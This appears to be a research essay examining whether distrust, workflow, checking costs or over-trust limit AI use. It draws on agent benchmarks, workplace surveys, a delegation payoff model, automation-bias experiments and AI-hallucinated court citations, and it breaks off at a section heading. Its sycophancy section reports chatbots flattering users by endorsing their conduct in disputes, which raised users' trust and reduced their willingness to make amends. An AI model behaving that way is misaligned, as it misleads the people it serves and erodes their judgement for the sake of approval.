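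The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

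The models became much more accurate over those 24 months, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and negligible gains on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this may be because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded, as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

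The results for predictability were mixed. Newer models' confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing successes from failures, and some of the newest models were worse at this. That distinction matters more to someone deciding which answers to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

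These results come from two benchmarks, with a single software set-up for each. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have all since released stronger ones. The scores can stay flat even when users see far fewer failures. For instance, the score for reworded instructions is the success rate after rewording divided by the rate before it. An agent that drops from 50% to 40% gets 0.8, and so does one that drops from 90% to 72%, although the first fails on 60% of reworded requests and the second on 28%.

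As in the delegation model, an agent can be worth using with checks long before it is reliable enough to use without them. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants have spread widely despite their errors because programmers review the output before it takes effect.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete paid work without help. It uses 240 projects, most of them previously bought from freelancers, in fields including architecture, animation, audio editing, game development and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200.

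An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators independently compare the result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The agent's "automation rate" is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 Manus, the best of the six agents tested, scored 2.5% and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Many failures occurred because agents could not check and fix their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building design or playing a game.

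Scores then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for that model, which was released in November 2026. It also gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so choosing Claude Fable 5.2 over either of them about doubled a client's chance of getting acceptable work.

The best of these agents still fails on nearly six projects in ten, so clients have reason not to hand over a project unsupervised. The index may also overstate how well agents can replace workers, because it leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole occupations.

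However, the automation rate doesn't distinguish between lack of capability and lack of reliability. An agent with a rate of 41.3% might always succeed on the same 99 projects, or it might succeed on a different set each time. A client could plan around the first pattern but not the second. The index is also weak evidence about everyday requests, since few people ask a chatbot to do work that would take a professional 11 hours.

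### Questions about voting

Chatbots also make mistakes on short questions with definite answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers asked common questions worded exactly as they appeared in Google's autocomplete suggestions.

In an October sample, 13.9% of AI answers about how, when and where to vote were inaccurate or out of date, according to the nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported a study in which nearly a third of such answers were incomplete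 or outdated, a broader category.

Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Someone who distrusts "AI" as a whole on this subject will therefore trust some services too little or others too much. When the researchers asked in Spanish, 32% of the voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

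An error rate alone does not show that people would be better off without the chatbot, because the alternatives have errors too. Britain's AI Security Institute found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues around the 2024 general election gained about as much knowledge as those who used search engines. But the study concerned general political knowledge, where one wrong detail may do little damage, while a wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting.

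### Accurate distrust and outdated distrust

The main objection to the unreliability view is that it may describe last year's systems. Someone who tried agents on freelance projects in October 2025 would have been right to conclude that they nearly always failed, since their success rate was 2.5%. By November 2026, the best model's rate was 41.3%. In the delegation model, working alone is the best choice at the earlier rate, but at the later one it is slightly better to use the agent and check its work, for a payoff of 4.48 instead of 4. People who gave up on AI after a bad experience have few chances to discover that it has improved.

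Chatbots also seem to be getting more accurate on election questions. In early 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported a test in which most testers rated about half of the chatbots' answers inaccurate. The 2026 figure of 13.9% came from different questions and judges, so the drop does not establish a trend. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended a web search over AI tools, but the tools were becoming more accurate.

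Rabanser and colleagues consider a stronger version of the objection, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep designing harder tests as models improve. This is a good reason to keep measuring reliability, but it is less persuasive for users whose work stays the same. If an accountant sorts the same kinds of invoice every month, errors on that job could become rare as models improve, even if agents keep failing the newest benchmarks.

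To tell accurate distrust from outdated distrust, researchers would need to measure beliefs and error rates together. Dietvorst and colleagues did this for one statistical model in their admissions experiment, and found that people overestimated how often it was right. For general-purpose AI, researchers could collect tasks from people's own work, including tasks they don't give to AI. Each person would estimate how likely a current system is to do each task correctly. The researchers would then run the system several times on each task and have experts grade the results without knowing the estimates. They would repeat the exercise with the same people as new models came out.

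Suppose the true success rate on one kind of task rose from 40% to 80% in a year. The pattern of users' beliefs about that rate would help distinguish between three explanations.

| Explanation | Average belief at the start | Average belief a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust is accurate | About 40% | About 80% |
| Distrust is outdated | About 40% | Still about 40% |
| People underestimate AI throughout | About 20% | Well below 80% |

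The comparison would have to cover one kind of task at a time, because people's average belief can match the system's average success rate even if they trust it on the wrong tasks. The study would also have to keep people who had stopped using AI, since their beliefs are the most likely to be out of date.

Researchers could then tell a random half of the participants the current success rate on their kind of task. If those people raised their estimates and handed over more work, outdated beliefs had been limiting their use. If they still did the work themselves despite raising their estimates, something other than doubts about accuracy was holding them back.

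## The case that usefulness, workflow and checking costs limit use

People who expect AI to do a task well may still do it themselves. The tool may not connect to the software they use, their employer may not encourage them to use it, or checking the result may take as long as doing the task by hand. If obstacles like these are the main limit, reorganising the work or making answers quicker to check would increase worthwhile use more than persuading people to trust AI more, which would have little effect.

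In *‘I don’t need help’*, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) interviewed Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland who uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides. Colleagues had told her that AI could make them, but she had spent time learning the skill and felt she didn't need help. She didn't object that AI's slides would be bad.

### What non-users say

AI use at work is growing quickly, but most US employees still don't use it every week. The share using it at least a few times a week was 11% in 2023, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*. It reached 28% in February 2026, according to Andy Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, also from Gallup, and 32% in August 2026, according to Gallup's ongoing tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*. In August, 16% of employees used AI daily and 53% used it at least a few times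 a year. Daily use varies widely by industry, at 44% in technology but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

The February survey covered 23,717 employees and included a question on why some of them rarely or never used AI. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the answers from employees whose organisations made AI tools available, so lack of access does not explain their low use.

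| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

The percentages for non-users add up to 171, so many people gave more than one reason. The survey cannot show which reason was decisive. Doubts about usefulness were much more common among non-users than among people who used AI occasionally. Some of those doubts are probably correct, because current AI can do less of the work in some occupations than in others. The barrier firms cited most often in the UK government's survey of businesses was a lack of identified uses.

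None of the published accounts of Gallup's survey mentions distrust of AI's answers as a reason for not using it. O'Brien and Sanders report that about a quarter of these non-users had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, and that about two in ten felt unprepared to use it well. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) adds fear of being replaced. If Gallup didn't offer distrust of the answers as an option, its absence isn't evidence that such distrust is rare. Employees who thought AI made too many mistakes may have said that it couldn't help with their work, so the survey would have counted a worry about reliability as a lack of usefulness.

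Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and asked the 2,502 who didn't use chatbots to rate five possible reasons (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The most common major reason was lack of interest (60%), followed by concern about how their personal information would be used (54%), distrust of the accuracy of chatbots' information (45%) and not knowing how to use them (29%). Only 3% gave fear of other people's judgement as a major reason. Another 30% called distrust of accuracy a minor reason, so three-quarters of non-users gave it as either a major or a minor reason.

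Many people who don't use chatbots therefore doubt their accuracy, though more of them lack interest. The two reasons are hard to separate. Some people lack interest because they have few tasks for a chatbot, and others because they expect its answers to be worthless. Non-users were also disproportionately old, and retired people may have less work to hand over than employees do.

### Support at work

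The strongest support for the workflow view comes from differences between employees. In organisations that provided AI tools, Kemp compared frequent use (at least a few times a week) between people who strongly agreed with a statement about their workplace and those who didn't.

| Statement | Frequent users among those who strongly agree | Frequent users among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| AI integrates well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% |
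| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% |
| My organisation supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organisation has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

These are correlations, so they don't establish Kemp's conclusion that fit and managers' support play "a critical role in driving" use. Use may also improve fit, since frequent users have had more time to work AI into their routines. Both may also depend on the job. Among people with access to AI tools, 67% of leaders were frequent users, compared with 46% of individual contributors (employees who don't manage others). Kemp points out that leaders do more of the writing, planning and analysis that AI handles readily. He is more cautious in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, where he warns that a link between using AI for more purposes and reporting higher productivity does not prove that one causes the other.

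Gallup may have asked only some employees about fit, such as those who had tried the tools. If 88% of one group and 55% of everyone else used AI frequently, the overall rate would be at least 55%. But the rates were 46% for individual contributors, 50% for project managers and 52% for managers, so the overall rate was probably closer to 50%. If Gallup did ask only some employees, the comparison is mostly about how often people use AI, and it leaves out many who never do.

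Gallup also has an interest in the result. Its *AI and Workplace Productivity* names managers' support and fit with existing workflows as the two conditions most strongly associated with frequent use, and ends by offering employers help with their management practices. The finding could still be right, since an assistant that can open the company's files is plausibly more useful than one that employees must paste everything into.

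Even if support increases use, some of the effect may come through trust. A manager who encourages employees to use AI also signals that the tool is safe and that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake. With clear policies, employees know which data they may share. An employer could introduce both measures to improve workflow, but they could increase use mainly by reassuring people.

### When checking takes as long as doing

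The time and effort needed to check output can limit use even when the tool fits the job and the manager approves. Elizabeth Bloch, a labour lawyer in Louisiana whom O'Brien and Sanders interviewed, uses ChatGPT to help draft letters in a diplomatic tone. She has also tried AI for legal research, but found that it made things up, even in tools built for lawyers. Research may produce more errors than letter-writing, and those errors take longer to find. Bloch can judge a letter's tone by reading it, but to check a citation she has to find the case and see whether it supports the point.

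In the delegation model, using AI and checking its work beats working alone when the chance of a right answer, p, is greater than c / (V − S). If the user's own work would be as good as a correct answer from the AI, V − S is the effort of doing the task, so the threshold is the effort of checking divided by the effort of doing.

With V = 10 and S = 4, doing the task by hand takes 6 units of effort. If checking takes 2 units, the threshold is 2/6, or 33%. Reducing this to 0.5 units lowers the threshold to 0.5/6, or about 8%. For a task that takes an hour by hand, that is equivalent to cutting the check from 20 minutes to five. If checking takes the full hour, the threshold is 100%, and using AI with checks saves nothing however accurate the AI is.

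Mistaken beliefs about AI also do less harm when checking is easier. The upper threshold, above which it is better not to check, rises from 95.5% to 98.9%, so checking becomes the best choice for nearly everyone.

| User's belief about p | True p | Payoff when checking costs 2 | Payoff when checking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 4, working alone | 5.3, checking |
| 30% | 97% | 4, working alone | 9.3, checking |
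| 97% | 80% | 0, relying unchecked | 8.3, checking |

The sceptic in the second row and the over-confident user in the third both do much better without changing their beliefs. Correcting those beliefs would not help them further, because checking is already the best choice for both.

However, the check has to stay thorough. Suppose a quick check costs 0.5 but misses one error in five, and each missed error costs 40. The average payoff from using the AI is then 10p + (1 − p)(0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 40) − 0.5. This exceeds 4 only if p is above 63%, compared with 8% for a quick check that catches every error and 33% for a slow but complete one.

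In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of AI's spread around the cost of checking its work. They compare the cost of automating each task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on people. In their model, the verification cost equals the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time before the true outcome becomes known, divided by the reviewer's experience.

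The delay matters because someone remains responsible for the work until its quality is clear. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a recommendation was good. Hiring a more experienced reviewer doesn't always lower the cost, because under the formula, a reviewer with twice the experience but three times the wage costs 50% more per check.

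Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They don't test the explanation, and early models were also better at short tasks than at long ones. Gallup's productivity figures give it only weak support. Kemp reports that 77% of people who used AI for coding said it had improved their productivity, compared with 65% of those who used it for search or research. Code is often easier to check than research, but coders may also be more practised at using AI.

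Catalini and colleagues describe the limit on growth as a "scarcity of trust", but the quantity in their equations is the cost of verification. Their paper therefore supports the checking-cost view more directly than the view that users are too distrustful. They predict that competition will push companies to deploy agents even when their work is too expensive to check, and that hidden errors will build up as a result. Expensive checking would then limit worthwhile use while total use kept growing. They also warn that having one AI check another would be cheap but incomplete, because both may miss the same errors.

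### Who is able to check

The effort of checking AI output depends on the user as well as the task. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports on interviews with 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil. When deciding whether to use AI, most participants gave more weight to whether they could check the result than to the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do."

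They typically used AI for page layouts, automated tests, forgotten syntax and simple database operations. They avoided it for overall system design and for business rules, where the right answer depends on knowledge of the project. These beginners mostly used AI more for work they understood than for work they didn't. For someone who can't judge an answer, c is effectively unlimited, and in the delegation model AI is then worth using only if it is right more than 88% of the time.

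Two participants described breaking their own rule. One used AI to connect an application to Google Maps without understanding how the connection worked, and still felt uneasy after a colleague had reviewed it. Another let AI write a business rule for a financial project without fully understanding the rule. The client noticed the error, and the team had to undo the changes.

Being able to check AI's work was not always enough to make people use it. One developer preferred to do the work himself when he already knew the software library, and participants also avoided AI for jobs that were quicker by hand. In the model, skill lowers c but raises S, the payoff from working alone. If c is 0.5, the threshold is 50% for an expert whose S is 9 and 8% for someone whose S is 4. AI may therefore be most useful to people who know enough to judge an answer but would take a long time to produce it themselves.

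The study is small, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts and LinkedIn. Software developers can also test much of the output. The interviews are better evidence of how some developers think about checking than of how much checking limits use in general.

Several participants worried that relying on AI was making their learning shallower. Bastos and Ribeiro point out that this could weaken the judgement people need to check AI's work. Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about professions, which train future reviewers by giving beginners routine work. If AI takes over that work, checking could become more expensive even as the systems improve.

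### Are privacy and ethical worries a kind of distrust?

Supporters of the trust view can object that Gallup's figures support their view. Employees who worry about privacy may doubt that the AI company will protect their data, and those with ethical objections may think the company behaves badly. If both reasons count as distrust, between 43% and 86% of the non-users in Gallup's survey cited distrust, depending on how much the two groups overlap. If neither counts, none of the common reasons is clearly distrust.

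The objection is partly right. In research on organisations, trust covers a party's benevolence and integrity as well as its ability, and many people think AI companies lack benevolence and integrity. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses at least to some extent to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

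Young Americans are also sceptical of the industry's leaders. CNBC and Generation Lab asked over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, but only 35% trusted him (Wilkins, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, 2026). For OpenAI's Sam Altman, 69% chose "don't trust", and more than three in four did so for Anthropic's Dario Amodei (The News International, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, 2026). Some of these answers may reflect unfamiliarity, since few people follow what all nine executives do. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

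But some worries about privacy or ethics aren't about the provider's character. Gallup's privacy answer also covered security and compliance, so it could apply to a nurse who trusts the AI company but isn't allowed to share patients' records with anyone outside the hospital. Someone may also oppose AI because they trust it to work well enough to put colleagues out of a job.

Distrust of AI companies also poorly predicts who uses AI. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in AI companies, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Over the same period, the share of adults using chatbots grew from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed the wording of its question. Widespread distrust did not prevent this large increase, though use might have grown faster if people had trusted the companies more.

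Gallup's comparison of non-users with infrequent users suggests that privacy worries do little to explain why some people use AI and others don't. These worries were almost as common among people who used AI occasionally (38%) as among those who never did (43%). Ethical opposition may explain more, since 25% of occasional users reported it, compared with 43% of non-users.

How far distrust limits the use of AI therefore depends on what people distrust. The clearest measure of distrust in AI's answers comes from a Pew survey, in which 45% of non-users called it a major reason for not using AI. Concern about personal information was a major reason for 54%, so distrust would look like a more important limit if it included that concern. YouGov found in February 2026 that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, but that figure doesn't separate distrust of the answers from distrust of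 the companies.

The distinction also affects which remedies would work. In the delegation model, a worry about data that feels like a loss of 4 rules out checked use when the checking cost is 2. Cutting that cost to 0.5 makes checked use worthwhile above (0.5 + 4) / 6, or 75%, which would win over some of these users. Also keeping the data on the user's own computer might remove the worry and lower the threshold to 8%. People who oppose AI on principle may not be weighing gains and losses in this way, and easier checking would probably not change their minds.

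## The case that users already trust too much

Making AI's answers easier to check helps only the people who check them. Some researchers worry more about people who accept AI's answers with little scrutiny than about people who avoid AI. If they are right, a campaign to raise trust could do harm by leading people who now check the answers to stop, and usage figures would not show that harm.

Researchers have suggested that people accept wrong answers because they tend to defer to machines, want to avoid the effort of checking, and are swayed by flattery and by fluent, confident wording. The evidence is better for some of these explanations than for others.

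### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In one study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the power to idle.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, looked for similar behaviour among chatbot users. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator.

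The experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven questions in a laboratory. 121 of them worked alone, and 238 had a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

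People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm. That is still a large effect, and people who said they trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

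### The effort saved by not checking

Checking the answer to one of these puzzles requires solving it, so the chatbot saves effort only for people who don't check. Not checking can be sensible when a mistake has no consequences. Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether people would be more careful if accuracy mattered. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they were right. The other group got no bonus or feedback.

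The first group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the second rejected 20.0%. The first group also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. By contrast, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became averse to using an algorithm after seeing it make errors.

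Even with a bonus and feedback, people followed most of the wrong answers they saw. They answered 64.2% of questions correctly without the chatbot, but 45.5% when the chatbot was available and wrong. The same people received both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether people tried harder because of the bonus or learned from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes.

The second experiment supports the effort explanation less. Some of its 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question, which should have made the chatbot's ready answers more attractive. They consulted it slightly less often than people without a limit (49.9% of questions against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often. But the share of its wrong answers that they replaced with the right one was about 12 percentage points lower, at 6.2%.

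### Flattery

Chatbots can also win trust by telling people what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

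The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, over eight rounds. They told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to make amends.

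The flattered group also trusted the AI more. They rated its competence and reliability 8% higher than the other group did, and its morality and integrity 9% higher. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Flattery therefore raised both attitudes that polls about "trusting AI" tend to mix together.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The second version was a stern critic, so people may have marked it down for its harshness, and they might have trusted a neutral adviser as much as the flatterer. Also, nobody could establish who had been at fault in the live conversations, so the flattering version may sometimes have been correct. A separate experiment with 804 people addressed the second weakness by using hypothetical disputes that the Reddit forum had already judged. Readers again trusted the flattering reply more, though it contradicted the forum's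 verdict.

The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment in which 801 people read replies that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. The supposed source made no significant difference to how much flattery changed their view of the dispute. Flattery also works when people think it comes from a human, so it is a different problem from deference to machines.

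People may find it hard to correct for an AI's flattery. In the live conversations, participants described the AI as objective or fair about as often when it flattered them as when it criticised them. Companies also have little reason to correct the flattery. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and a company that judged its chatbot by trust or repeat visits would count the flattering version as an improvement.

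### Fluent and confident wording

Shaw and Nave suspect that people scrutinise an answer less when it is fluent and sounds confident. In their first experiment, access to a chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

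But the chatbot presented its wrong answers confidently, with a short explanation, and the researchers did not test a more hesitant version. The rise in confidence could have come simply from having a second opinion. In Cheng and colleagues' hypothetical disputes, some people read a reply in the style of a close friend, and others read the same content in a neutral, machine-like style. The style made no significant difference to how right readers thought they were. This comparison varied friendliness rather than confidence, so neither team isolated the effect of confident wording.

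### Invented cases in court

Outside the laboratory, wrong answers often go unnoticed. Court filings are an exception, because an opponent or a judge may look up the cited cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York injury claim against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, along with quotations from them. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

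Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 during the year, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, although recent figures may rise as Charlotin finds more cases. He attributes most of the fall to better AI, and thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

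Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Some of them may have known that an answer could be wrong but not how to check it, which would make the difficulty of checking part of the problem, along with trust. Still, checking whether a case exists can be free, and Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, offers tools for it.

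Lawyers have less excuse, because they know how to look up a case and their profession expects them to. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the great majority came from solo practices or small firms, where there may be no colleague to review a draft. Even a direct warning may not be enough. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do it again, and then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

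### Why the count is not a rate

These cases show that over-reliance happens, but not how common it is. The database can include only mistakes that a court noticed and wrote about. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw, a major legal database. The count can also rise because judges have started looking harder.

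*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected and disputed cases, so some of its 100 entries may not involve AI. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries, and lawyers or their teams for 18%. Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes more mistakes. That comparison would require knowing how many filings each group had prepared with AI.

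Nobody knows what share of court filings prepared with AI contain invented citations. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides an earlier US count of 955 cases with such citations by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets about one in 41,000. Clio, which sells legal software, acknowledges that many of the 40 million cases involved no AI and that courts miss some invented citations. For both reasons, the true rate for filings prepared with AI is higher than one in 41,000.

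Even that rate would not measure over-reliance, because it leaves out the invented citations that people caught before they reached a court. Ten could reach a court because AI invented ten and nobody checked, or because it invented 10,000 and people caught 9,990. The first case would suggest that users are careless, and the second that they are nearly always careful.

Researchers have come closer to measuring how often invented references appear in scientific papers, where they can check every reference and not just those that someone has complained about. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 111 million references in 2.5 million papers with databases of published work. Some references failed to match even before chatbots became popular, usually because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since then.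 By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.27% of references in a large collection of journal articles and 1.91% in a repository of social science and law papers.

Many papers contained a small share of invented references among real ones, as one would expect if authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions without looking each one up. Most of the invented references did not come from a few careless authors. Editors and reviewers rarely removed them. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published journal versions. But the researchers could not see how many invented references authors had caught before submitting, so they too measured the mistakes that got through, not the share of mistakes that people miss.

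### Do the experiments exaggerate carelessness?

Laboratory experiments often expose people to far more errors than they would see in everyday use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and so was the advice in the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. People who are used to a more accurate system may trust the one in the experiment out of habit, which makes them look careless.

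Shaw and Nave's own figures give this objection some support. Averaged across the chatbot's right and wrong answers, people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 45.8% for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If people had consulted and followed it at the same rates whatever its accuracy, access would have improved their scores as long as it was right on more than about 36% of questions. Under the same assumption, a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would have raised their score to 69%.

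Rare errors may be harder to catch. Operators of very reliable machines tend to become less vigilant, and someone who has seen a hundred right answers has little reason to examine the next one. Suppose users miss 80% of errors when the AI is wrong half the time, and 95% when it is wrong 2% of the time. They accept 40 wrong answers in every hundred in the first case and about two in the second, so they are still much better off with the more reliable AI, even though they check it less carefully.

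Whether two errors in a hundred are acceptable depends on the stakes, so relying on an AI without checking its work can be sensible for a holiday itinerary but reckless for a court filing. In the delegation model, relying unchecked on an AI that is right 98% of the time gives 9.0, compared with 7.88 for checking, if the penalty for an unnoticed error is 40. If the penalty is 400, as it might be for a lawyer, relying unchecked gives only 1.8.

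The objection applies less to flattery, because Cheng and colleagues' flattering model was not unusually sycophantic. They confirmed that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

### Trusting too much and too little

Over-reliance in some people does not rule out under-reliance in others. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. The third experiment shows what such people missed and what they avoided. These are the shares of questions that participants without a bonus or feedback got right:

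| Use of the chatbot | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Once or never | 47.6% | 41.9% |
| Twice or more | 77.2% | 26.8% |

People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the pattern is what one would expect if frequent users trusted the chatbot too readily and the others passed up help.

The first experiment suggests the same thing. When the chatbot had the right answer, people with access to it still got 29% of the questions wrong. At most four of those 29 percentage points came from people who saw the right answer and rejected it, so at least 25 came from people who never asked. By comparison, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 points. Not asking was understandable with a chatbot this unreliable, but with a good one it would lead to avoidable mistakes.

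The same person can also trust AI too much on one task and too little on another. A lawyer might believe AI is right 97% of the time on legal research, when the real figure is 80%, and so file its citations unchecked. She might also believe it is right only 30% of the time on letters, when the real figure is 97%, and so write them all herself.

With the delegation model's usual values for both tasks, a general message about AI could change her payoffs as follows:

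| Message | Research | Letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| "Trust AI more" (both beliefs rise by up to 10 points) | 0 | 7.82 | 7.82 |
| "Trust AI less" (both beliefs fall by 10 points) | 6.8 | 4 | 10.8 |
| The true success rate for each task | 6.8 | 8.5 | 15.3 |

On average across the two tasks, she believes AI is right 63.5% of the time, well below the true figure of 88.5%. In a poll, she would appear to trust AI too little, but a warning would help her more than encouragement, because her worst mistake is on the task where she trusts it too much.

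A lack of trust therefore limits her use of AI for letters, while she trusts it too much for research. A general campaign to raise or lower trust would fix only one of these problems.

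## Do people use AI they say they distrust?

The lawyer in this example uses AI only where she trusts it. Many real users seem less consistent, since they tell pollsters that they distrust AI but use it every day. If use keeps growing while stated trust stays low, then stated trust doesn't seem to be what limits use.

Growth in AI use without trust shows that people can take up AI for other reasons, such as better tools or easier checking. Use might still have grown faster if people had trusted AI more. Whether people use AI they distrust also depends on what counts as use, because opening a chatbot once takes much less trust than letting it file a tax return.

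### Breadth and depth of use

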